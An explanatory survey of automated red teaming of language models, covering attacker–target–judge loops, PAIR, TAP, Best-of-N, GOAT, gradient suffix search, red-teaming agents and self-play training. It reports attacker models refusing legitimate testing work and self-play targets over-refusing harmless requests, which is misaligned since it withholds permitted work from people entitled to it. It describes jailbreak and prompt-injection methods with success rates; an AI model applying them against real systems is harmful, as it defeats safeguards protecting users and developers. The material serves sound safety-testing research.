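# Automated red teaming of AI models: methods, comparison with human testers, and limits

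## What automated red teaming is and how its parts fit together

Automated red teaming uses one AI model to look for inputs that make another misbehave. An attacker model writes the inputs, a target model answers them, and a judge decides which answers count as failures. The judge may be a short program, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Developers use the results to estimate how easily a model misbehaves and to collect examples for correcting it.

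Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace the term "red teaming" to American military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. A red team played the adversary, and a blue team defended and fixed the weaknesses the red team found. The practice spread to computer security and airport security before AI developers adopted it. In all these fields, red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would.

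### The vocabulary of attacks

Suppose a school publisher offers a homework tutor built on a language model and instructs it never to write a pupil's essay. A pupil claims to be a teacher who needs a sample essay, and the tutor writes one. The pupil's message is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse.

A prompt injection is an instruction that makes a model disobey someone with higher authority. Suppose the publisher has also told the tutor to answer only in French. If the pupil types that this rule no longer applies, and the tutor switches to English, the injection is direct, because the user typed it. If the tutor opens a web page about pencils, and a hidden line on the page makes it recommend one brand, the injection is indirect, because it came from content the model read. The pupil may never see it. NIST (2025), the American standards agency,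 attributes the underlying weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Attacks on databases have exploited a similar flaw for decades.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. NIST classes jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack, meaning an attack by the system's own user, and a pupil who overrides the publisher's rule to get an essay has arguably done both. The distinction is still useful because a jailbreak gets around a rule about content, while an injection violates the order of authority that determines whose instructions the model should follow.

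A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. The pencil seller wants a recommendation, can edit one web page, cannot change the publisher's instructions, has never seen the model's internal workings and can make perhaps fifty attempts. Without a threat model, a test result is close to meaningless. A tester who lets the simulated pencil seller rewrite the publisher's instructions will succeed every time but won't learn whether editing a web page would have worked.

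A static benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs that a tester runs unchanged against each model, such as two hundred requests for essays sent to every new version of the tutor. Verma and colleagues compare running a benchmark to rerunning old software tests, and red teaming to finding new bugs and writing tests for them.

The usual measure for either is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of goals, on which an attack succeeds. The two versions can give very different figures. If a tester tries twenty messages on the tutor for each of ten essay topics, and one message succeeds on each of six topics, the rate is 3 per cent of attempts but 60 per cent of goals.

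### The loop, step by step

Testers first set a goal, such as "get the tutor to write a full essay", that is specific enough for a judge to check. They usually draw it from a harm taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm the test should cover. If the list omits a harm, nobody tests for it. The list can also describe a harm wrongly. Verma and colleagues point out that an invented detail may help a novelist but ruin legal advice, so one definition will not suit every product.

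The attacker model then writes an input, using the goal and whatever the threat model allows it to know. It must write fluently, have some grasp of the target's weak points, and vary its attacks. Variety is the hard part because an attacker that has found an attack that works tends to repeat it, which researchers call mode collapse. An attacker may also stray from the goal or succeed by breaking the rules of the test. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) guards against rule-breaking with automatic checks that reject any attack outside the threat model.

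Next, the target responds. The target should be the full system that people will use, including its standing instructions, filters and search tools. Testing the model alone can miss a fault that a search tool introduces, or report one that a filter would have stopped. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the target would refuse the same message again.

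The judge reads the input and the answer and returns a verdict or a score. It has to be practical to run many thousands of times, which rules out using a person for most of the work. It also has to be accurate, because an attacker that learns from a faulty judge will learn to exploit its errors.

After the verdict, the attacker revises its input and tries again until it succeeds or uses up its query budget, the number of tries it is allowed. Some systems skip revision and generate a very large number of inputs in one pass. The system saves each successful attack with the target's answer, and developers can study it or train on it. However, the saved attacks may include many versions of the same one, and a developer may block an attack's wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

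### A worked example from 2022

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) started with such a single pass in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target at the AI company DeepMind was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). A hand-written text placed before each conversation guided the chatbot's behavior by describing a polite and respectful assistant. The chatbot had none of the refusal training that later chatbots receive, so the figures below are historical and don't indicate how current models behave.

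The attacker was the same Gopher model with a different opening text. The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, trained to recognise offensive remarks in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, a collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. Given a question $x$ and a reply $y$, this classifier returned a probability $r(x,y)$ that the reply was offensive. A value of 0.5 or more counted as a failure.

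The attacker model generated questions in four ways. In the zero-shot method, it saw no example questions. It received only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, and continued the list. It produced half a million distinct questions, most of them ordinary small talk, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7 per cent.

The few-shot method put five of the earlier zero-shot questions into the attacker's prompt as examples. The researchers drew them at random with weights proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/T}$, where $r(x,y)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that reply $y$ to question $x$ was offensive, and the temperature $T$ was 0.1. A question whose reply the classifier rated as certainly offensive was therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn as one whose reply it rated as certainly harmless. In the supervised method, the researchers instead trained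 the attacker further on the zero-shot questions that had produced offensive replies, with a single pass through the data to preserve some variety.

The last method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward was $-\log(1-r(x,y))$, which climbs steeply as the classifier approaches certainty: about 0.7 at a probability of one half and 4.6 at 99 per cent. Left alone, this would drive the attacker towards one winning question. The researchers therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with, and gave it a weight $\alpha$ in the training objective:

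$$\text{loss} = \alpha \cdot (\text{drift penalty}) + (1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{reinforcement-learning loss}).$$

Lowering $\alpha$ produces more successful attacks but less varied questions. Perez and colleagues measured variety with Self-BLEU, a score for how much each question's wording overlaps with that of the others; a lower score means a more varied set. The table shows their results, with questions that people wrote for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset in the last row.

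| Source of the questions | Replies flagged as offensive | Questions flagged as offensive | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
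| Few-shot, 7-billion-parameter attacker, T = 0.001 | 13.4% | 36.1% | 33.7 |
| Human writers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

At the weakest penalty, the attacker succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had learned to repeatedly ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, because that question drew nasty answers. The success rate looks like the best in the table, but these questions probably give the worst survey of the chatbot's faults.

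Difficulty and variety trade off less strictly than the first six rows suggest. A much smaller attacker, given examples chosen almost entirely from past successes, matched the success rate of the mildest form of reinforcement learning and produced much more varied questions. But over a third of its questions were themselves offensive, so it tested how the chatbot responds to rudeness more than how it fails with a civil user.

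Perez and colleagues concluded that their machine-generated questions compared well with those of paid human adversaries. The comparison somewhat favours the machine, because the reinforcement-learning attacker was trained against the chatbot under test, whereas the people wrote their questions while talking to other, much smaller chatbots, and only their opening questions were used. There is better evidence that the two sources turned up different things. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies in the automated test, 37 did not occur in the human dataset.

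All these rates also depend on a classifier's labels. On the human dialogues, those labels matched the human ones 84.5 per cent of the time. The classifier rated far too many of the attacker's questions as offensive, because the human provocateur had always spoken first in its training data and it had learned to associate the opening turn with offensiveness. The researchers fixed this by putting "Hello" before the question.

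Since the parts are separate, the researchers could swap one and keep the rest. They kept the replies to the same half-million questions but replaced the offensiveness classifier with a program that searched for thirteen consecutive words from Gopher's training data. It found 1,709 replies with copied text. Then they changed the goal, using a new heading to generate questions about phone numbers and a simple pattern-matcher as judge. Out of 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number. Of the distinct numbers, 479 also appeared in the training data. About 200 of these were helplines, which the chatbot sometimes cited in the wrong context. It almost always misused numbers that were rare in the training data, for example by giving one out as its own. The same test for home addresses produced one address, which was apparently made up. Perez and colleagues took that as a sign of low risk,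 though the result covers only the kinds of questions the attacker asked.

The loop also ran over conversations of up to sixteen turns between the attacker and the chatbot. Offensive replies became more common as these conversations went on, and one offensive reply made another more likely. Single-question tests could not have revealed either pattern.

Some findings suggested a direct fix. For example, the chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people. The researchers found that joke 546 times in the training data, and a developer could delete those copies.

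### The human effort of the same year

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, another AI company, used human attackers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and collected 38,961 attacks. Each attack was a conversation, typically of one to four turns, in which the worker tried to make an AI assistant say something harmful. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the worse one. This doubled the chance of catching a bad reply and produced pairs of better and worse replies, which the researchers used to train a model to score harmlessness. At the end the worker rated the attack from 0 to 4.

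The targets came in three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and four types, from a nearly plain language model to one trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. By the harmlessness score, only the models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they increased in size. In the team's earlier tests on a static benchmark of fixed prompts, a model given a long prompt full of examples of good behavior had seemed much less toxic than a plain one. Live attackers found almost no difference between the two. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a person in conversation.

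The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack, and engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations and could finish at least two such sets an hour, which implies up to roughly 3,900 hours of work. About 50 people produced some 80 per cent of the attacks. Because the pay rewarded volume, some workers settled on a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another. This repetition resembles mode collapse in automated red teaming and has much the same cause.

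The workers also had to look for harmful text and read it. Following advice from professionals who deal with abusive content at technology companies, Ganguli and colleagues warned people clearly, let them choose their own topics and encouraged breaks. A second group of workers, who reviewed finished conversations, could preview a transcript and skip it. These reviewers reported little distress (an average of 0.31 for "upset" on a scale from 0 to 4), and several said they enjoyed the work. But those ratings come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, and they provide little evidence about the effects of months of exposure or about anyone who quit.

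Human raters also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. When three reviewers and the original attacker rated the same conversations on the five-point scale, their agreement was 0.32 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Why developers wanted automation

The obvious reason to automate red teaming is cost. At the crowdworkers' rate, half a million attacks would have cost about $770,000 in wages, although the crowdworkers' attacks were conversations, which are a richer test than single questions. Ganguli and colleagues described manual work at scale as "expensive (and possibly slow)" and published their data partly so that others could build automated methods. A developer also has to repeat the work for each new model, because attacks collected against one model become less useful once its successor has been trained to resist them.

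Perez and colleagues also argued that an outside adversary needs only one attack to work, while the defender has to worry about all of them, and that outsiders can use language models to attack at scale too. The developer can go first, has full access to the model and its training data, and can run unlimited queries, though a few hundred people typing by hand could not make much use of those.

Automated red teaming still relied on people. The classifier in the DeepMind experiment learned what "offensive" means from conversations written by human adversaries and labelled by human annotators, and Perez and colleagues recommended human review wherever the classifier was unreliable. Automation increased the number of attacks that a given amount of human work could support. Developers still complain that red teaming is hard to scale. In *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announced an attacker model trained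 on the scale of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs, OpenAI wrote that existing approaches to red teaming were "not scalable, creating a bottleneck".

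## Attackers that search by prompting and rewriting

Reinforcement learning, as in the 2022 experiment, changes the attacker's weights (its internal numbers). From 2023 onwards, several research groups kept the weights fixed and used their computing power to search for attacks that work. With these methods, a tester can use almost any language model as the attacker and add a new technique by describing it in the model's instructions. Most of these methods are also black-box, meaning that the tester only needs to send messages to the target model and read its replies, as an ordinary user would.

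### Rewriting with feedback

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). The attacker model starts with a goal, a description of its task and some example attacks, with explanations of why they might work. It writes a message and the target answers. A judge marks the answer as a success or a failure, and the program adds the message, answer and verdict to the attacker's conversation. Before writing another message, the attacker has to write out how it could improve on the last one. The target receives each message as a new conversation, so its earlier refusals don't affect its next answer.

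Chao and colleagues gave each goal 30 parallel conversations of at most three rounds, or up to 90 messages in all, and stopped at the first success. They preferred many short conversations because most successes came in the first or second round. Performance dropped in conversations longer than 50 rounds because the attacker got stuck in a loop. Much of PAIR's success therefore seems to come from starting new conversations rather than from repeated rewriting within one. The researchers also wrote three sets of instructions for the attacker, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority, and the role-play set produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on one target.

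That target was Vicuna, an open model with very little safety training. The test used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, against models from 2023 and early 2024. PAIR succeeded on 88 per cent of the requests against Vicuna, 73 per cent against Gemini Pro, 48 per cent against GPT-4, 4 per cent against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.

The "twenty queries" in the title is slightly too low for GPT-4. Successful attacks took 23.7 messages on average, not counting the requests on which PAIR failed. If every failure used all 90 messages, the average over all requests was about 58.

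### Branching and pruning

A PAIR conversation follows a single line of rewriting. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, let it branch. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), writes several versions of each attempt, throws out those that have drifted from the goal, and continues from the ones that score best. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, describes it as a beam search, a standard way of exploring many paths while keeping only a few promising ones. With the settings that Mehrotra and colleagues used, the loop runs as follows:

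```
attempts = [the goal itself, with an empty history]

repeat up to 10 times:
    candidates = []
    for each attempt in attempts:
        the attacker writes 4 new versions, using the attempt's history
        add them to candidates

    remove every candidate that no longer asks for the goal

    for each remaining candidate:
        reply = target(candidate)
        score = judge(goal, reply)            # from 1 to 10
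        if score is 10: return candidate      # success, so stop
        add the candidate, reply and score to its history

    attempts = the 10 candidates with the highest scores

return "no jailbreak found"
```

If TAP's filter removed nothing, a run could send 340 messages, but most runs end far sooner. Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 harmful requests, using Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. Their message counts include failed runs.

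| Target | TAP: requests broken | TAP: messages per request | PAIR: requests broken | PAIR: messages per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

PAIR does better on GPT-4 here than in the paper that introduced it, which used different requests and a different judge, attacker and version of GPT-4. TAP's lead over PAIR under the same conditions is therefore more informative than either method's success rate alone.

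The researchers also removed one part of TAP at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84 to 48 per cent, even though they ran this version 40 times on each request and counted the request as a success if any run worked. Without the filter, the rate fell to 72 per cent and the number of messages more than doubled.

The filter is there because an attacker's rewrites can stray from the original goal. If the goal is to learn how to cut down a stop sign, a rewrite that asks how to repair a fallen one will probably get a helpful answer, but that answer doesn't show whether the model would explain how to cut one down. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that without the filter, such rewrites can take all ten places in the next round from attempts that still pursue the goal.

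### Random variation in bulk

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, used no attacker model. Their program randomly changes the spelling and capitalization of a harmful request while keeping it readable, sends it to the target, and has a judge grade the answer. If the target refuses, the program makes a new random version, without using the refusal to guide the changes. It stops at the first success or after $N$ attempts. The researchers set $N$ as high as 10,000 and checked every apparent success by hand, since over thousands of attempts even a fairly accurate judge will mark some failures as successes.

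The test set was 159 requests from HarmBench, another public collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6 per cent of these when asked once in plain wording. With 100 random versions of each request the rate was 41 per cent, and with 10,000 it was 78 per cent. GPT-4o reached 89 per cent with 10,000 versions. With 100 versions, it gave harmful answers to half of the requests, and the run cost $9. The method also worked on images of text, with random fonts and colours, and on speech, with random changes of pitch, speed and background noise.

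Many of these successes depend on chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful text message again, it worked only about 30 per cent of the time. They found no pattern that separated the successful versions from the others, which leaves a developer with little to fix. Still, with 500 attempts per request, making random changes produced between 3.5 and 22 times as many successes as repeating the plain request, depending on the target.

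The results followed a fairly regular curve. Hughes and colleagues fitted

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b},$$

where ASR is the share of requests broken within $N$ attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each target. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that $b$ is about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts nearly halves the left-hand side. On that curve, breaking 90 per cent of the requests would take about 220,000 attempts on each. From the first 1,000 attempts alone, the researchers predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although they consistently guessed too low for the weakest targets.

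If each attempt at a request has a fixed chance $p$ of success, the chance that the request survives $N$ attempts is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially. The average over many requests shrinks more slowly because their values of $p$ are very different, so the easy ones fall early and the hard ones remain. A forecast therefore depends on the number of very hard requests, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the results follow a clean power law. It models the values of $p$ as log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and attributes a reported switch to exponential growth at high $N$ to the limited size of the test sets. A forecast from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 has some support, but the figure of 220,000 is little more than a guess.

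### Attacking over a whole conversation

PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N all look for one message that works. People often try several approaches in the same conversation, and *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker built at Meta that does the same. GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) gives the attacker model a goal, along with descriptions and examples of seven known techniques. These include setting the request in a fictional scenario, burying it among harmless tasks and forbidding the target's usual refusal phrases.

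At each turn, the attacker writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about its own progress, a strategy and a message. The target sees only the message, along with the earlier messages and replies. The conversation runs for up to five turns. A judge checks each of the target's replies only after the conversation ends, and the conversation counts as a success if any reply is harmful.

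Pavlova and colleagues held ten conversations for each of the 100 JailbreakBench goals, with up to 50 messages per goal. At least one conversation succeeded on 97 per cent of the goals against Llama 3.1 8B and on 88 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo. Success is much more likely in ten attempts than in one. If each conversation had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would also be 97 per cent.

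Five turns may be too few to recover from a poor opening. Pavlova and colleagues set this limit because the oldest target could handle only short conversations, and they expect higher success rates without it. The attacker must also follow long and complicated instructions, and it sometimes responds to its chosen strategy instead of carrying it out.

### Search that needs the model's internals

Gradient-based suffix search instead adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a harmful request and optimises it until the target agrees to help (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) describes how a program uses the model's internals to calculate which replacement tokens look most promising at each position. The program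 then tests a batch of strings with one random replacement each, keeps the best and repeats. In Chao and colleagues' comparison, this took about 256,000 queries per request and nearly two hours on a specialised processor, while PAIR took 34 seconds. The resulting strings usually look like gibberish, so they are easy to filter. A filter for improbable text cut the suffix method's success on Vicuna from 56 to 3 per cent, but PAIR's only from 88 to 81.

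A tester without access to a model's internals has to build the suffix on an open model and rely on the attack transferring to the target. Reports of how well this works differ widely. Suffixes made on Vicuna broke GPT-3.5 on 57 per cent of requests in Chao and colleagues' test, but on only 4 of 50 in Mehrotra and colleagues' test. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that developers may have updated their models against the method. Even with full access the advantage is uncertain, since published success rates on Llama 2 range from 2 per cent in Chao and colleagues' test to 54 per cent in the figures that Mehrotra and colleagues cite.

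### Agents that choose their own attacks

Dozens of attack methods have been published, so a tester has to decide which to run and how to combine them. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou et al., 2025) gives that decision to an agent, a language model that plans and carries out a task in several steps. Users can add new attacks to the agent's toolbox, from simple rewording to optimisation algorithms. The agent also records how well different combinations of attacks have worked, whereas earlier agents recorded only individual successes. It can write its own test cases from a broad category of risk, so it does not need a list of harmful requests.

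Some evidence suggests that combining methods is worthwhile. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an agent that attacks other AI agents, and no single technique dominated across the full set of tests. In the tests with customer-management software, the agent typically needed two to five rounds to succeed.

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, present an agent from the security company Dreadnode. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a message (such as translating or encoding it) and 130 scoring tools, then runs the attacks and sorts the results by severity. In their case study, a single operator tested Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, on 68 goals. The agent ran 674 attacks, totaling 7,727 tries, in about three hours without anyone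 writing code. It used TAP, Graph of Attacks with Pruning (a related search) and Crescendo, which escalates gradually from harmless questions.

Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85 per cent, but their own breakdown supports a rate of 62 per cent, counting both full and partial jailbreaks. They class 401 of the 674 attacks as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial and 253 as refusals. The 85 per cent figure matches the 573 results that the system logged as "findings", of which 152 were of low severity. The other 421 findings equal the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined, so the 152 low-severity findings appear to be refusals. One model, Kimi K2, served as both attacker and judge.

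The target was probably also easy to attack, since attacks that didn't transform the message succeeded 80 per cent of the time by the same measure. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that success against a mid-sized open model from April 2025 is a poor guide to results on the most advanced systems.

Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The agent can misread its instructions or choose a weak strategy, and the scoring models share the faults of the models they score. A full assessment would take days rather than three hours. They also haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, so the case study shows that the agent saves labour but not that it chooses attacks well.

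Testers can use the same loop to look for misconduct that nobody asked the target model to commit. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, gives an auditor model a short description of a situation to explore, such as an office assistant that comes across evidence of fraud. The auditor simulates the users and the results of the target's tools, so the target appears to be working in a real company. It can also rewind the conversation and try another path. A judge scores the whole transcript for several kinds of conduct, such as deception or flattery, because there is no single forbidden answer to check for.

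### Attackers that refuse

Safety training can make a model refuse to write attacks even for a legitimate test. Chao and colleagues tried three models as attackers against Vicuna. GPT-3.5 produced jailbreaks on 69 per cent of requests, compared with 78 per cent for Vicuna itself and 88 per cent for Mixtral, both open models. They suspected that safety training had limited GPT-3.5, though they also noted that it was harder to keep to the required format. Pavlova and colleagues avoided the problem by using a "helpful-only" model, which Meta had trained to help whether or not a request was safe.

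Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model in charge of the whole test in Dreadnode's agent sometimes treats the operator's objective as harmful and refuses to plan the attacks. Advanced models with strong safety training do this for sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons, and the team chose its Kimi model for that reason. Such refusals may leave the most dangerous subjects least tested, and a low number of successful attacks there could reflect the attacker's refusals rather than a robust target.

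### The attacker's ability relative to the target's

An attacker model needs to be capable as well as willing. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability matters. They removed the refusals of 22 open models by training them briefly on about 1,500 harmful examples, which changes a model's weights but doesn't teach it to attack. They then ran four prompting methods, including PAIR and TAP, on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They tested each pair on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and kept the best method's result.

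They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. Success against a given target depended on the gap between the two scores. If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, both as fractions, then

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\delta + c,$$

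where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The typical target had $k = 1.73$ and $c = -0.79$. An attacker that scores 62 per cent, like the best in the experiment, should therefore break about 68 per cent of requests on a target that scores 40 per cent, 31 per cent on an equal, and 5 per cent on a target that scores 85.

Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their ability scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse some harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the same trend as the other models. A target's ability is therefore a useful guide to its defences only when developers put similar effort into safety.

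The choice of judge mattered less than the PAIR and TAP papers had assumed. With the same attacker, a better judge more reliably picked out the most promising message, but it barely changed how many requests succeeded when the researchers checked all 25 attempts. The attacker's ability may also explain some of the differences between published methods. Crescendo did well in its original tests with GPT-4 as the attacker, but trailed PAIR and TAP when Panfilov and colleagues gave all of them the same attackers and query budget.

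Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may need less of this machinery. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff and colleagues (2025) had four of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, try to jailbreak other models in conversation. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) gives their overall success rate as 97.14 per cent. This fits the finding that more capable models are better attackers, but an overall rate doesn't show how any one attacker did against a stronger target.

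Neither experiment covers the models of 2026, and Panfilov and colleagues' strongest attacker was already much less capable than their strongest target, OpenAI's o3. Their curve implies that a developer who keeps using the same attacker will see success rates fall as its models become more capable, even if their safety training doesn't improve. The curve assumes that exam scores reflect a model's skill at attacking. That would no longer hold if training could turn a weak model into a strong attacker.

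## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning and self-play

Training changes an attacker's weights, so practice on one target can make it better at breaking others. An attacker with fixed weights can store a record of what has worked, but its underlying skill doesn't change. Training takes far more compute than prompting, and a trained attacker learns whatever earns the reward, including tricks the testers never intended.

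### The training objective

In reinforcement learning, the attacker model is a policy: given a situation, it assigns a probability to every text it could write. A typical objective adjusts the policy's weights, $\phi$, to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[v(x)\,s(g,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(x\mid g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid g)}\right]$$

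The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many goals, attacks and replies. The other terms are:

- $g$, the attacker's goal, with anything the threat model lets it know about the target;
- $x$, the attack that the policy $\pi_\phi$ writes after reading $g$;
- $y$, the target's response to the attack;
- $v(x)$, which is 1 if the attack obeys the threat model and 0 if it doesn't;
- $s(g,y)$, which is 1 if the judge decides that the response achieves the goal and 0 otherwise;
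- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the attacker from before training;
- $\beta$, a number that sets the weight of the penalty.

The first half of the formula rewards valid successes. The second half is the drift penalty that Perez and colleagues used in 2022, which grows when the attacker favours texts that the original model would rarely have written. The original model writes ordinary language, so gibberish incurs a large penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the trained attacker is typically 1,000 times as likely as the original to write the attacks it produces, the penalty is about 0.69, which cancels most of the reward of 1 for a success. As in the 2022 experiment, the attacks become less varied if the weight is too small, and the attacker learns little if it is too large.

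He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe a common way of turning such rewards into changes in the weights, called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and each attack receives a score

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes attacks with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If two attacks out of eight succeed, each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight succeed. An attacker therefore learns most from a target that it can sometimes beat, and a developer's most robust model may be a poor one to start on.

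### Training the attacker and target together

A fixed target also encourages mode collapse, because the attacker can keep getting rewards by exploiting a single weakness. OpenAI has observed that automated red teamers often repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that don't work. Self-play is meant to prevent this by training the target as well, so that a successful attack is soon no longer rewarded.

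In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both attacker and target. Each round starts with a short harmful or harmless request. The attacker rewrites it to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious, and the target answers the rewritten request. In each role, the model first reasons in notes that the other role can't see. A separate classifier then labels whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

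The target gets a reward for a harmless answer and an equal penalty for a harmful one. It also gets a reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and a penalty for the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of both amounts. It gets a further reward if its rewrite keeps the intent of the original request, so it can't gain by turning a harmless request into a harmful one.

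This design draws on a result about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a judge gives the target a negative score for an unsafe answer and zero for a plain refusal, and the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The target can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt gave it a negative score, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt, which is impossible at equilibrium. The target's answer to every possible prompt is therefore safe.

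This broad conclusion depends on training reaching an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, so a harmful response that the judge mistakenly rates as safe still satisfies the guarantee. The game they used for training also differs from the one in the proof because it adds a penalty for refusing harmless requests.

The experiments give more modest support. Liu and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed, and used 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. When they trained only the attacker, against a fixed target, it kept a high success rate but matched the original intent only about half the time, the same score an attacker would get by making every request harmful. When they trained only the target, on a fixed collection of attacks, it soon resisted nearly all of them but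 did worse than the self-play model on most tests with other jailbreaks.

The best self-play model complied with 24.0 per cent of the adversarial requests in WildJailbreak, a public test set. The headline claim of a 65.5 per cent improvement compares this with 69.5 per cent for a model trained only as a target. But the self-play model had also received extra training on ordinary conversation. A target-only model with the same extra training complied with 43.2 per cent, which reduces the improvement to 44 per cent. The gap was narrower on DAN, another set of jailbreaks, at 39.6 per cent against 45.2 per cent. The training requests also came from WildJailbreak, so DAN may be the better guide to performance on unfamiliar attacks.

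The self-play model was safer than the target-only model, but it failed to help with more of the harmless requests that looked suspicious (19 per cent, compared with 11 per cent). Without the private notes, self-play produced a model that resisted almost all attacks but failed to help with 53 per cent of these harmless requests.

Sharing weights between the roles also had side effects. The attacker sometimes refused to write harmful attacks because the target's safety training had affected it too. The finished model has also been trained to write attacks, which a developer may not want in a product. Liu and colleagues consider this a small risk and note that separate models would reduce it but require more computing power. Their tests covered mostly one family of small models and only single messages.

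### What GPT-Red can change and see

OpenAI used separate models for the attacker and defender when it trained GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026. It released the models that learned from GPT-Red's attacks but kept GPT-Red internal. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red mainly for prompt injection against agents that read files, search the web or use other software.

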